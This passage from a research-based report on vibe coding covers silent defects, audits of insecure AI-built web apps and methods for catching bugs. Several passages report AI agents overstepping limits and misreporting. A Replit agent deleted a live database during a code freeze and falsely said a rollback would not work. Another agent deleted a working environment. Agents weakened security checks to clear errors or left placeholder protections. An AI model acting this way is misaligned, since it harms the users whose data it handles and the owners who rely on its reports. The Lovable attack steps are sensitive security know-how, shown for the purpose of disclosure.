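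Mild defects in small apps are also worrying because many apps may share them. When 500 clinics buy the same booking program, the first to notice a fault can report it, and the supplier corrects it for all of them. If each clinic vibe-codes its own app and the AI makes the same mistake every time, each must discover it separately. A silent defect that would have cost 1,000 euros in total could then cost up to 500,000. Nobody has measured how often AI repeats a mistake across different people's apps, although Mehta's agents often made the same wrong repair five times in a row. Rare defects can also do far more harm if attackers look for them.

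### Visible failures can be catastrophic

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit, which runs a platform for building software with AI. The agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The loss was obvious. In the model, a visible failure that costs 20,000 euros is as bad as a silent failure that costs 50 euros each time and that people notice one time in 400.

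Lemkin nevertheless got the data back, because he knew it was gone. When he asked about restoring it, the agent said that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. That was false, and he would have lost the data if he had believed it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced a separation between test and live databases, and NDTV quotes him as saying that users can restore a backup with one click. These measures deal well with a sudden deletion but do less for a total that has been slightly wrong for two years, because every backup from that period contains the same error.

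The reported outages at Amazon are harder to interpret. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, unnamed employees told the Financial Times that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services, its cloud computing business, in December 2025. Kiro had reportedly chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Amazon blamed user error in configuring access controls and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times had reported at least two such outages, and Amazon called the claim of a second "entirely false".

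The dispute resumed in March 2026, after a fault in Amazon's online store left some customers unable to check out. Fortune (2026) cited a Financial Times report that internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. The company also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, is sceptical of both rebuttals.

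Amazon has an obvious interest in its version, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. The accounts of December's outage are partly compatible, since an agent can delete an environment only if somebody has given it access that allows it. Either way, an agent or an engineer damaged a working system, which is different from writing defective software. These cases are good evidence that agents with access to live systems can cause serious visible failures, but they provide little evidence about defects in the programs agents write.

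A subtle defect can also cause an outage. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions a more serious outage in October 2025, when AWS was down for 15 hours and services such as Snapchat and Venmo also failed. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. Millions of people could see the failure, but the bug had presumably been in the software for some time before the right conditions triggered it.

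### Do late fixes cost more?

There is only weak evidence that a bug costs many times more to fix if it survives until late in a project, though advocates of early testing often say so. If they were right, every latent defect would be expensive. The software engineering newsletter Computer Things traces the popular figure of 100 times to a supposed study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". The researcher Laurent Bossavit looked for the study and found that it does not exist.

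Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, tested whether defects take longer to fix when they are found later. They used data from 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged their time on each defect. Coding mistakes took a median of 10 minutes to fix when a reviewer found them, 13 minutes in system testing and 16 in acceptance testing, when users try the software. Mistakes in the requirements took 13 minutes at the first review and 24 in system testing. Only one of the differences was statistically significant, a threefold rise. Older studies had reported increases of 37 to 250 times.

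The data stop before delivery, however, so they do not cover defects that reach users. All the projects followed the same disciplined process, with personal reviews, peer inspections and a coach, which is close to the opposite of vibe coding. Menzies and colleagues also measured only the developers' time, and they suggest that the effect may still occur in very large systems or poorly managed projects.

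The argument about silent defects does not depend on the claim about late fixes. An AI may take one minute to correct the clinic's monthly total, whether the manager asks in the first month or the twenty-fourth, but the fix does not recover the 14,400 euros she overpaid in the meantime.

### When the argument holds

A subtle defect is likely to do more harm than an obvious one under these conditions:

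- The defect is silent as well as rare, or silent and common.
- Each failure does real harm, but to somebody who can't see it or has no reason to report it.
- People use the software long enough for many failures to occur before anybody notices.
- Nobody compares the output with an independent record, or people have stopped doing so.
- The owner can undo visible failures, for instance by restoring a backup.

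The clinic's monthly total meets the first four conditions once the doctor's pay depends on it, while the late reminder fails the second. The last condition depends on how the manager runs the app. If she keeps no backup of the diary, a single deletion that she notices within seconds could do more harm than two years of wrong totals.

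## How secure are vibe-coded applications that are live on the internet?

Most live vibe-coded applications are probably insecure. Deng and colleagues audited 200 live vibe-coded web applications and found that 182 had security holes an outsider could exploit. They did not audit human-written applications in the same way, so it isn't clear how much of the problem comes from vibe coding. Automated scans of apps built with Lovable found holes in a smaller share of apps, about one in ten in 2025 and one in six in 2026, but each scan looked for only one kind of hole.

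### Defects that only attackers trigger

Suppose the clinic's app sends each patient a link that ends in their booking number, such as 1041. The app shows whichever booking has that number and never checks who is asking. Every patient who clicks the link sees the right page, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the flaw. A patient would see somebody else's booking only after mistyping the number. At 40 visits a day, a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 visits would happen about once a year.

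An attacker changes 1041 to 1040 on purpose, sees another patient's name and phone number, and writes a short script to fetch the rest. The formulas for rare defects assume that people use the software without knowing where its defects are, but an attacker chooses the input that triggers the defect, so *p* rises from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1. Because people rarely trigger the defect by accident, the clinic's manager is also less likely to find it before an attacker does.

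Such holes usually go unnoticed too. Copying the bookings leaves the diary unchanged, so the manager sees nothing wrong, and a patient who later gets a scam call has no reason to connect it with the clinic. One failure can also expose every record. Kemper (2025) points out in *When the Vibes Are Off* that customers and regulators are even less able than the makers to detect such holes, particularly when they cannot read the source code.

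Being small or obscure gives an app little protection, because attackers search automatically. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) describes hackers who scan the whole internet for easy targets. It also quotes a vibe coder who posted "Guys, I'm under attack" and explained that he was slow to work out what was happening because he was not technical. But a security hole does no harm until somebody exploits it, and many vibe-coded apps hold nothing worth stealing.

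### An audit of 200 live applications

People rarely label their applications as vibe-coded, so Deng and colleagues identified them from traces that the tools leave behind:

1. They searched GitHub for signs of Claude Code or Lovable, such as a settings folder named after Claude, and found 74,800 projects.
2. They kept the 38,078 that were applications or tools, had some documentation, and were neither trivial nor enormous. Each had at least 500 lines of code and ten saved changes.
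3. They kept the 9,041 in which AI had made the first saved version, at least 90% of the saved changes and at least 90% of the lines.

The researchers drew 200 at random from the 984 web applications that were live. Two coding agents, each working with two different sets of security instructions, audited the code of every application in the sample and produced 11,150 reports. Merging the duplicates left 2,125 possible security holes. Another agent traced whether an outsider's input could reach each one and tried a harmless probe on the live site, which reduced the number to 1,287. Two researchers separately reviewed each remaining hole and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

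After so much filtering, probably few of the 1,186 are false alarms. Two outside security researchers examined 20 of the applications without seeing the audit's results and found no holes it had missed. By the rule of three, up to 15% of the applications could still have a missed hole that such a review would find. The audit's method also found 95.7% of the known holes in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice application.

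At least one hole turned up in 182 of the 200 applications, or 91.0%, with a margin of sampling error of about four points either way. The median among those 182 was six holes. Deng and colleagues rated 65.77% of all the holes as critical or high in severity, and sorted them into the categories of OWASP, a foundation that publishes a standard list of web security risks:

| Category | What goes wrong | Share of holes | Share of applications affected |
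|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | The app doesn't check whether a user may see or change a record | 28.6% | 64.0% |
| Injection | The app treats text from a visitor as a command or as part of the page's code | 16.8% | 54.0% |
| Authentication failures | The app doesn't properly check who the user is | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Cryptographic failures | The app protects secrets with weak encryption or none | 9.4% | 36.5% |
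| Security misconfiguration | Somebody left a setting unsafe | 9.1% | 36.5% |
| Five others | Outdated components, missing logs and so on | 21.3% | 6.0% to 28.5% each |

The booking link that shows any patient's details would count as broken access control. Applications of up to 5,000 lines had an average of 2.1 security holes, compared with 12.4 in those over 20,000 lines. But the smaller applications had more holes per thousand lines (0.85 against 0.22), so a small app like the clinic's is not safe just because it is simple. The averages for the smallest group are rough because it included only 15 of the 200 applications.

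### How the holes arose

For each security hole, two of the researchers read the code, its comments and its change history, and described how the hole arose. They identified eight *failure modes* in three classes. In a *memory defect*, a security requirement gets lost as the project grows. In an *objective defect*, the agent puts a working feature ahead of security. In a *knowledge defect*, the agent or the user doesn't recognise that the application needs a protection.

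| Class | Failure mode | What happens | Share of holes | Critical or high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (13.5%) | Incomplete change propagation | The agent protects one part of the app but not the others | 9.3% | 66% |
| Memory | Forgotten obligations | The agent marks a security task as unfinished and nobody returns to it | 4.2% | 90% |
| Objective (23.1%) | Demo-oriented design | The agent builds in a stand-in, such as fake encryption, to get a demonstration working | 14.7% | 79% |
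| Objective | Function-fix side effects | The agent weakens a protection to make an error go away | 8.4% | 77% |
| Knowledge (63.4%) | Hidden security rules | The app lacks a protection that nobody asked for | 55.5% | 58% |
| Knowledge | User-dependent security | The agent leaves a step to the user, who doesn't know about it | 6.1% | 67% |
| Knowledge | Hallucination | The code relies on something that doesn't exist, so a protection does nothing | 1.1% | 62% |
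| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | The user's own instructions are unsafe | 0.8% | 100% |

One of the forgotten obligations is a sign-in page that works as follows:

1. The visitor types an email address and a password, and the app reads both.
2. The app looks up the account with that email address.
3. A comment in the code says to add a password check once the database has a field for passwords, and "For now, just log them in."
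4. The app signs the visitor in.

The app never checks the password, so anyone who knows a customer's email address can open that customer's account. The owner can sign in normally with her own details, so she would discover the flaw only by trying a wrong password. A customer who mistyped their password would still get in. Anyone who read the code would see the comment immediately.

The example of incomplete change propagation comes from an app with functions for extracting video frames and transcribing speech. Such an app accepts requests at addresses called *routes*. The agent wrote a check that rejects any request without an API key, a password-like code that identifies the sender. It applied the check to a new group of routes but not to eleven older ones, which anyone could still use without a key. Someone who tested the new routes would see the check working, and would find the hole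 only if they remembered to test the older routes too. Deng and colleagues also found the reverse, in which the agent adds a new route without a check that protects the rest of the app.

More than half of the holes come from breaking hidden security rules, such as storing passwords in scrambled form or checking permissions on the server and not just in the browser. A clinic manager who asks for a booking page doesn't ask for these things, and the page looks the same without them. But the researchers inferred each cause from the finished project, usually without the conversation that produced it. They could identify an insecure instruction only if somebody had saved it in the project's files, so some holes they attributed to hidden rules may have come from a user's request.

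Hallucination caused only 13 of the 1,186 holes. Most code that relies on invented functions breaks visibly, and somebody fixes it. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* cites an early 2026 assessment of more than 200 vibe-coded applications, 91.5% of which had a hole traceable to hallucination. In the Deng study, at most 13 of the 200 applications, or 6.5%, had such a hole, so the two must define hallucination very differently. The article also gives 2.74 as the ratio of AI to human flaws in general, but that was CodeRabbit's highest figure for security issues.

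Hallucinated package names can create another kind of security hole. Kemper explains that coding tools often invent the same names repeatedly. An attacker can publish a malicious package under one of those names and wait for an agent to install it.

### The missing comparison with human-written applications

Deng and colleagues had no comparison group of human-written applications of similar size and purpose, audited in the same way, so their study can't show how much vibe coding adds to the risk. They found broken access control in 64.0% of their applications, against 3.74% in OWASP's figures, but they warn against comparing the two directly because the scope and detection methods differ so much. The four AI audits used 128 hours of computing time on the 200 applications and would probably have found plenty of security holes in human hobby projects too.

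The closest comparison is CodeRabbit's, which found security issues 1.5 to 2 times as common in AI-written pull requests as in human-written ones. If the same ratio held here, human-written applications would average about three or four security holes, compared with 5.9 across the 200, and most would also have at least one. This is a rough guess, because a reviewed pull request is quite different from a whole application.

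The choice of applications may also have affected the 91%, though it is hard to say in which direction. The sample includes only public code, so it leaves out companies' private products. Some of the applications are probably exercises or portfolio pieces with no real users, whose owners had little reason to secure them. The severity ratings measure what an attacker could do, so a critical hole in an app with no real data may be harmless. Leaving out the smallest projects probably raised the average number of holes. But people who document and publish their code may be more careful than the typical vibe coder.

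The 90% threshold measures who wrote the code, so people may have reviewed some of these applications closely without changing a line. That seems uncommon, since half of the 9,041 projects had 8.4 days or less between their first and last saved changes. The sample covers only two tools, though the results were similar for both. One of the auditing agents, Claude Code, had also written many of the applications, so it might have overlooked its own typical mistakes. The second agent and the outside researchers reduce this risk.

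Newer models still make these mistakes. Deng and colleagues had agents running on GPT-5.6 models redo 70 of the original tasks, and the agents reintroduced the same vulnerability in about a quarter of 1,680 runs.

### Insecure code that passes its tests

Ordinary tests check that software does what its users need, so they seldom reveal what else it allows. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (September 2026), Bai, Waseem and colleagues gave 150 Python security tasks to seven agent systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini. In some tasks the agent had to write a secure version of insecure code. In others it had to repair a known vulnerability in a real open-source project, and the prompt named the vulnerability. The researchers counted a *silent failure* when the code ran and passed the available functional checks but was still insecure. This differs from Uddin's use of the term for wrong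 answers, since the answers here were right.

Automatic tools flagged 252 of the 1,030 usable results, and manual review confirmed 170 as silent failures. They fall into three groups:

| Group | What the agent did | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Left out a protection that the task needed | 48.2% | Kept a dangerous function that was already in the code |
| Introduction | Added a hole that was not there before | 30.6% | Wrote a signing key or password into the code |
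| Inadequacy | Added a protection that an attacker can get round | 21.2% | Kept visitors out of private folders by comparing file names as plain text |

In one case of omission, the original code built an operating-system command from a visitor's text. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables but still passed the text to the system, so an attacker could insert a short command of their own. The tests passed because they used only harmless text.

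The 170 cases are about 17% of the results, but Bai and colleagues don't present this as a failure rate. They chose many of the tasks to find more examples of patterns they had already seen or had seen too rarely, and they tested only one small, now old model. The groups are more informative than the total. As in the Deng study, the most common problem is a missing protection.

The inadequate protections scored highest on average for ease of exploitation, at 17.7 out of 100, compared with 10.7 for omissions and 8.0 for introductions. The researchers suggest that a weak protection may be more dangerous than none, because a reviewer sees that a check exists and moves on. This is plausible, but the scores come from matching patterns in the code, and the study did not test how human reviewers react.

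Four of the systems divide the work among several AI roles, and most of those four include a reviewer. The reviewer rarely flagged the hole in the confirmed cases, but the study includes only holes that reached the final code, so it can't show how many the reviewers stopped. On 26 of the tasks, at least three of the seven systems left the same kind of hole, and these holes account for 107 of the 170 cases. The overlap isn't surprising, since the systems shared a model and nearly identical prompts, but it suggests that an attacker who learns which holes a model tends to leave could look for them in many people's apps.

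### The Lovable vulnerability

The best-documented incident concerns Lovable, the Swedish company whose tool built part of the Deng sample. The hole has the number CVE-2025-48757 in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Lovable's apps run mostly in the visitor's browser and keep their data in a database from another company, Supabase. In many web applications a server fetches the data for each visitor, but here the browser queries the database directly, using a key that anyone can see. Supabase makes the key public on purpose. What protects the data is *row-level security*, a set of rules in the database that determine which rows each visitor may read or change. If the rules are missing or wrong, the attack is simple:

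1. Open the site and look at the requests that the browser sends to the database.
2. Copy one of them and change it to ask for every row in the table.
3. Send it, and receive everybody's data.

In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes finding the hole on 20 March 2025 in Linkable, a site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites, where he could read the email addresses of about 500 users. He and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script that visited the homepages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase and tried the same change on each request. By the next day, the script had found 303 open endpoints (addresses that return data) in 170 of the projects, or 10.3%. They exposed names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys, which a thief could use to run up charges in the owner's name.

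Linkable presumably worked normally for its 500 users, because none of them would rewrite a database request by accident. About one in ten of the projects the script checked was open. The script looked only at homepages and didn't sign in anywhere, so it probably missed some security holes.

Linkable also shows how a repair can fail. When Palmer tested the site again in May, the rules seemed to work for signed-in visitors, but when he removed the sign-in information from the request, the database let him read and write anything. He added a record for himself and marked it as paid without paying.

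By Palmer's account, Lovable first denied the problem on X. It confirmed receipt of his email on 24 March but never sent a proper answer. On 24 April it released a security scan that checked only whether an app had any row-level rules, so a rule that let everybody read everything would pass. Palmer published the vulnerability on 29 May, and the company responded on X that it was "not yet where we want to be in terms of security". According to Albergotti, Lovable had told users in April that a site built with its product was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", while recommending a human security review for sensitive data.

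Palmer and Low worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, so they had a motive to publicise the vulnerability. But another engineer, who was not involved in their scan, reported breaking into several of the showcased sites in 47 minutes on 14 April and finding home addresses and how much people owed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and notes that Lovable disputes the catalogue entry on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data.

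Lovable's position is fair for customers who can write database rules, but much less convincing for the people without technical training whom the product is meant to serve. Even experts find the design difficult. Alex Stamos, then head of information security at SentinelOne, told Albergotti that users can be connected directly to a database correctly, but that the odds of doing so are "extremely low".

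### Exposed apps in 2026

Lovable apps still had the same kind of security hole in late 2026. MovilZona's *Grave problema de seguridad* (2026) reports that Crissy Field's November study of 159,041 apps found open databases behind 24,664 of them, or 15.5%. The exposed material included passports, contracts and more than 200,000 messages. *Tausende Lovable-Apps legen Nutzerdaten ohne Login offen* (Dobler, 2026) adds that anyone could retrieve email addresses from 7,403 of the sites. The share is higher than the 10.3% of March 2025, but the earlier scan covered only homepages of showcased projects, so the two figures don't show that the problem has grown.

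Sites built without AI can have open databases too. *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page by Abbi Labs, which sells security checks, quotes a September 2026 study by the security firm UpGuard. UpGuard checked about 300,000 websites that use Supabase, whether or not they were built with AI, and found 16,326 databases with tables that anyone could read. That is about 5%, a third of the rate among Lovable apps. But UpGuard looked only for a table called "users", so it would have missed open tables with other names. Some of the 300,000 sites must also be vibe-coded. The comparison suggests that Lovable apps are worse than average but doesn't show by how much.

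The largest numbers come from apps that people published without restricting who could open them. According to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026), the security company Claroc found 37,571 apps built with the AI assistant Grok, and 35,578 of them (95%) needed no sign-in. Most were games, landing pages and calculators, which their creators may well have wanted to be public. About one in ten of the open apps contained internal business or personal data, and roughly 2%, or about 700 apps, held material the researchers rated as high or critical. One was a contractor's timesheet with every employee's password in its code.

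When the researchers published an app, "Anyone with the link" was already selected in the account they used. The links contain random words, but people can find them by searching services that record internet address lookups. When the researchers shared an app made with ChatGPT's app builder, the default setting was "Only me". Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported in May that the security firm Red Access had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with tools from Lovable, Replit and two other companies. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. Some of those tools also made apps public by default.

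Claroc also found a fault in the code itself. The researchers had Grok build a customer list for a sales team of four, and Grok added sign-in buttons without being asked. When somebody signed in, the app did two things in the wrong order:

1. It added the person to the team.
2. It checked whether the person belonged to the team.

The check therefore always passed. An outsider with a Google account could view every customer, and the researchers used such an account to edit one record and delete another. The four colleagues would see a working sign-in page. To find the hole, one of them would have to sign in with an account that should be refused, which is easy but not an obvious test to try.

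Lovable's own platform has also had a security flaw, which The Next Web reports left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days in 2026. Vibe coders can't prevent that kind of failure by checking their own apps.

According to Abbi Labs, since 30 October 2026 Supabase no longer makes new tables reachable from the browser by default. Tables that were already reachable stay that way until the app's owner changes the settings.

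## Which checks catch subtle defects?

No single check catches every subtle defect. A check that runs the program has to trigger the defect and then detect that the result is wrong. Someone reading the code can find the defect without triggering it, but still has to know what the code should do.

Few people have measured how well the checks work in vibe coding. Siddeeq and colleagues counted 272 reports of safeguards in the sources they reviewed. Of these, 149 only recommended the safeguard, 85 described somebody using it, and 38 evaluated it. Sixteen of those evaluations found a benefit, eight had mixed results, four found that the safeguard fell short, and ten gave no separate result. All four that fell short involved automated testing or scanning, and in one of them AI-generated tests made repairs worse. Human review had eight beneficial results, one mixed and none negative, but some of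 the favourable evaluations covered a whole tool, so they don't show how much the safeguard itself contributed.

### Human review

A reviewer reads the code and works out what it would do in situations nobody has tried. One who knows about race conditions could see that the clinic's app checks a slot and fills it in two separate steps, which could let two patients book the same slot. Review can also expose silent defects, but a reviewer who doesn't know that the clinic pays its doctor only for kept appointments may not notice that the monthly total is wrong.

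Reading the code can reveal defects that repeated prompting fails to fix. *Vibe Coding in Practice* describes a team building a code-analysis tool whose results did not display. The team asked the AI to fix this, but each attempt added hundreds of lines without solving the problem. When the team finally read the code, they found a simple mismatch between the two halves of the program.

The main limit on code review is time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, apparently Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work. Of those who could compare, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said easier. Reviews that were less thorough than the reviewer wanted had become more common for 47% and less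 common for 19%. Subtly incorrect code had become more common for 40% and less common for 26%. One interviewee described an AI change that fixed a problem but also damaged the way nearly everyone views their mail, which the team realised only after merging it. The survey measured perceptions, and only 9% of the people invited responded.

Many changes get no human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub. No one, human or AI, reviewed 61% of them, and people took part in reviewing only about 16%. AI authorship may not be the reason, because in projects that received both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of the human comments on the AI-written pull requests were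 instructions to an AI agent.

### Review by a second AI

An AI reviewer has time to read all the code, but it misses many defects. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, collected 90 AI-written patches for Django, a web framework, that had all passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. Stricter tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude models then reviewed every patch with access to the original bug report and the ability to run the code, but without seeing the stricter tests.

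Claude Opus 5.5, the largest of the three, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at its low effort setting and 45% at high effort. High-effort reviews cost about 12 cents each. It rejected two of the 35 correct patches at each setting. If one patch in six is wrong, as in the benchmark's Django patches, high-effort review would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%. Asking the same reviewer again probably adds little, because Opus gave the same verdict in all 20 repeated reviews.

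The true catch rate may be higher. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test may check for behavior that the bug report doesn't require, so some of those acceptances may have been reasonable. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, whose product uses AI review in this way, but the results do little to promote it.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, tested AI reviewers on 174 real pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. The best systems found about a third of the bugs. They ran on older models than Shen's and had no bug report describing what was wrong, as is the case when a vibe coder asks an AI to look over an app. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the bugs, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. Sensible comments are therefore weak evidence that the code is right. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers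 should help human reviewers, not decide alone what to merge.

### Tests written from the requirements

A test can expose a silent defect if its expected result comes from somewhere other than the code. This is probably why the models that Konstantinou and colleagues tested did better when they wrote the tests before seeing any code. Someone who knows the clinic can supply better expected results than the AI that wrote the app, and doesn't need to read code. For example, the manager could specify that if ten patients book in March and two cancel, the monthly summary should show eight. The app would show ten, so the test would fail.

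*Vibe Coding in Practice* recommends turning requirements into concrete scenarios and checking every change against them. The team found that AI tools tend to ignore security, speed and reliability unless someone clearly asks for them. Their template for such requirements includes an event, its source, the conditions, the part of the system, the expected response and a way to measure it. A scenario for preventing double bookings might read: "Two patients press the button for the same slot at the same moment while the clinic is open. The booking page gives the slot to one of them and tells the other within two seconds that it is taken." This advice comes from the team's experience, and they did not measure its effect.

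Such tests are good at catching silent defects in normal use, but they catch a rare defect only if the person writing them thinks of the conditions that trigger it.

### Property-based testing

An ordinary test checks one example, while a property-based test checks a general rule on many automatically generated inputs. The method began with QuickCheck, a library for the programming language Haskell, and Hypothesis later brought it to Python, as Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* (2019) recounts. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe three things that the author of such a test must supply:

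- a *property*, the rule that should hold for every valid input
- a *generator*, which produces the inputs
- an oracle, which checks the rule on each result

Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. When one breaks the rule, it searches for the simplest input that still does.

For the double booking, the property is:

for every set of booking requests, every order in which the app carries out their steps, and every slot *s*: (number of patients booked into *s*) ≤ 1

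The words about order are essential. A test that generated thousands of bookings and ran them one after another would pass, because the app's check works when nobody else is booking. The generator therefore has to choose the order of the steps as well as the slots. Patients A and B each have two steps, in which the app checks the slot and then writes the name. These four steps can happen in six orders:

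| Order of steps | Result if both want the same slot |
|---|---|
| A checks, A writes, B checks, B writes | Only A gets the slot |
| B checks, B writes, A checks, A writes | Only B gets the slot |
| Both check, in either order, and then both write, in either order (four orders) | Both get the slot |

If the generator picks one of three slots at random for each of two patients, they want the same slot a third of the time, and two-thirds of the possible orders of their checks and writes then break the rule. Each generated input has a 2/9 probability of exposing the defect, so the chance of missing it in 100 inputs is (7/9)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 80 billion. In the clinic, only one booking in 2,000 collides with another. The simplest failing input would have two patients requesting one slot, with both checks running before either write, which also explains the cause.

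A second property, for the late reminder, is that it goes out exactly two hours before the appointment on the clinic's clock. If the generator picks booking dates throughout the year and appointments up to four weeks ahead, about 8% of the inputs will span a clock change, so 100 inputs will almost certainly include several. The AI could still repeat its time-zone mistake in the test.

Experiments suggest that property-based tests often need only a small number of inputs to catch a fault. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, planted faults in programs. Of the faults the tests caught, 76% were caught within the first 20 inputs. AI can also write the tests. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an agent test 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 bug reports. In a reviewed sample of 50 reports, 56%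 described real bugs, at about $10 per real bug. One function in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud was supposed to split a collection of data into pieces, but it repeatedly returned the first piece. The agent caught this by checking whether the pieces, put back together, matched the original.

Naziri and colleagues applied the same agent to ten large programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of them as new bugs and rejected three. Most of the bugs the agent found produced wrong results, and they had survived in widely used programs. The study doesn't show how many bugs the tests missed. The agent took the property for 78% of its tests from the program's documentation, an advantage it would lack in most vibe-coded apps. For the clinic's app, the AI would have to guess the rules unless the manager stated them.

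### Contracts

A *contract* states what must be true before a piece of code runs (a precondition), after it runs (a postcondition) or at all times (an invariant). The program can check these conditions as it runs and stop with an error when one fails, which makes a silent defect visible. *VibeContract* (Wang, 2026) proposes that the AI write contracts before the code, a person check them, and the AI then write code and tests to satisfy them.

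Wang asked GPT-5.2 Instant to "Build an ATM Java project for me". The part of the program that created a bank account accepted any values at all, including a negative balance. Wang then had the model write contracts for it:

| Item | Condition |
|---|---|
| Account number | It must not be missing or empty |
| PIN | It must be between 0 and 9999 |
| Balance | It must be a finite number, and zero or more |
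| After creation | The account must hold exactly the values supplied |

The model's second version of the code refused invalid values, but this is a single example with no measured effect. The published contracts also cover only account creation, so they would not stop a later withdrawal from overdrawing the account. That would need an invariant that the balance never falls below zero.

Where the program enforces a contract also matters. The rule that a slot can be booked only once belongs in the database, because it has to hold when the booking is saved. A precondition that the slot is free would not prevent double bookings, because the clinic's app already makes that check and the other patient books the slot just afterwards.

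### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every possible input, including rare ones. The programmer uses a formal language such as Lean to state what the code must do, and a program checks each step of the proof that the code does it. According to Lean (2026), Amazon's cloud business uses code backed by more than 12,000 lines of proof to add the random noise that protects people's privacy in data analysis. Microsoft is rewriting its core cryptographic library, SymCrypt, and verifying it in the same way. These are small components with exact definitions of correct behaviour, which few booking apps have.

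kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a proved data-compression program with 105 million runs on generated inputs. The proved code had no memory errors. The author did find two bugs, both outside the proof. One allowed an attacker to make the program unavailable, and nobody had specified that this should be impossible. The other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the program needs in order to run.

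The proof checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bug, since fixed, that made Lean accept a bogus proof of that theorem. According to Computer Things, such bugs are much rarer than mistakes in the specification. It gives the example of a function called "inc" that should add one to a number but subtracts one. The code is "provably correct" if the specification requires only that it take and return a whole number.

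### Staged release and monitoring

In a *staged release*, a few users receive a new version first, and everyone else gets it if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from visible defects. If a fault would cause 200 failures a day across a national service and takes a day to repair, releasing to 1% of users first would cause two failures instead of 200.

Double bookings are different because they depend on how many people are booking at once. With a hundredth of the users choosing from the same slots, each booking is about a hundred times less likely to collide. The first stage would produce about one double booking in 50 days, so the service would probably go ahead with the full release. Silent defects pass through every stage unless somebody compares the results with an independent record.

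*Monitoring* continues to check software after release. Automatic error reports catch crashes, but catching a silent defect requires a rule or a second count. In England's Covid-19 reporting system, a daily comparison of the cases received with the cases passed to contact tracers would have shown that some were missing. For the clinic, automatically comparing the monthly total with the diary would raise the chance of noticing the error from 1 in 24 to nearly 1. In the earlier cost model, that cuts the expected loss from €14,400 to about €600. Wang suggests running contracts as monitors in live software, though they must not slow it down much.

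Siddeeq and colleagues have no separate category for staged release or for monitoring, so their review offers no measurements of either in vibe coding.

| Check | Catches rare defects? | Catches silent defects? | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Yes, if the reviewer recognises the pattern | Yes, if the reviewer knows the right result | People took part in reviewing about 16% of AI-written pull requests |
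| Second AI | Sometimes | Sometimes | The best setting rejected 55% of wrong patches, and the best systems found a third of known bugs |
| Tests from requirements | Only under conditions the author lists | Yes | AI tests written before the code caught 25% of hard faults |
| Property-based tests | Yes, if the generator covers the trigger | Yes, if the property covers the result | 65 new bugs confirmed in ten large programs |
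| Contracts | Yes, once something triggers them | Yes, by making them visible | Nothing beyond one example |
| Machine-checked proof | Yes, within the proved part | Yes, for the proved properties | No memory errors in proved code over 105 million runs |
| Staged release | Partly, by limiting the damage | No, without a comparison | Nothing in vibe coding |
| Monitoring | Yes, after the first failure | Yes, with a rule or second count | Nothing in vibe coding |

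### Better prompts, agents and models

It would be easier if the AI made fewer mistakes to begin with. Deng and colleagues tested this when they had agents redo 70 of the original tasks. They restored each project to its state before the hole appeared and checked whether the same or a similar hole came back. They ran each of eight set-ups three times per hole, changing one thing at a time:

| Set-up | Runs in which the hole came back |
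|---|---|
| Baseline: GPT-5.6-Terra with a short, non-expert request | 25.7% |
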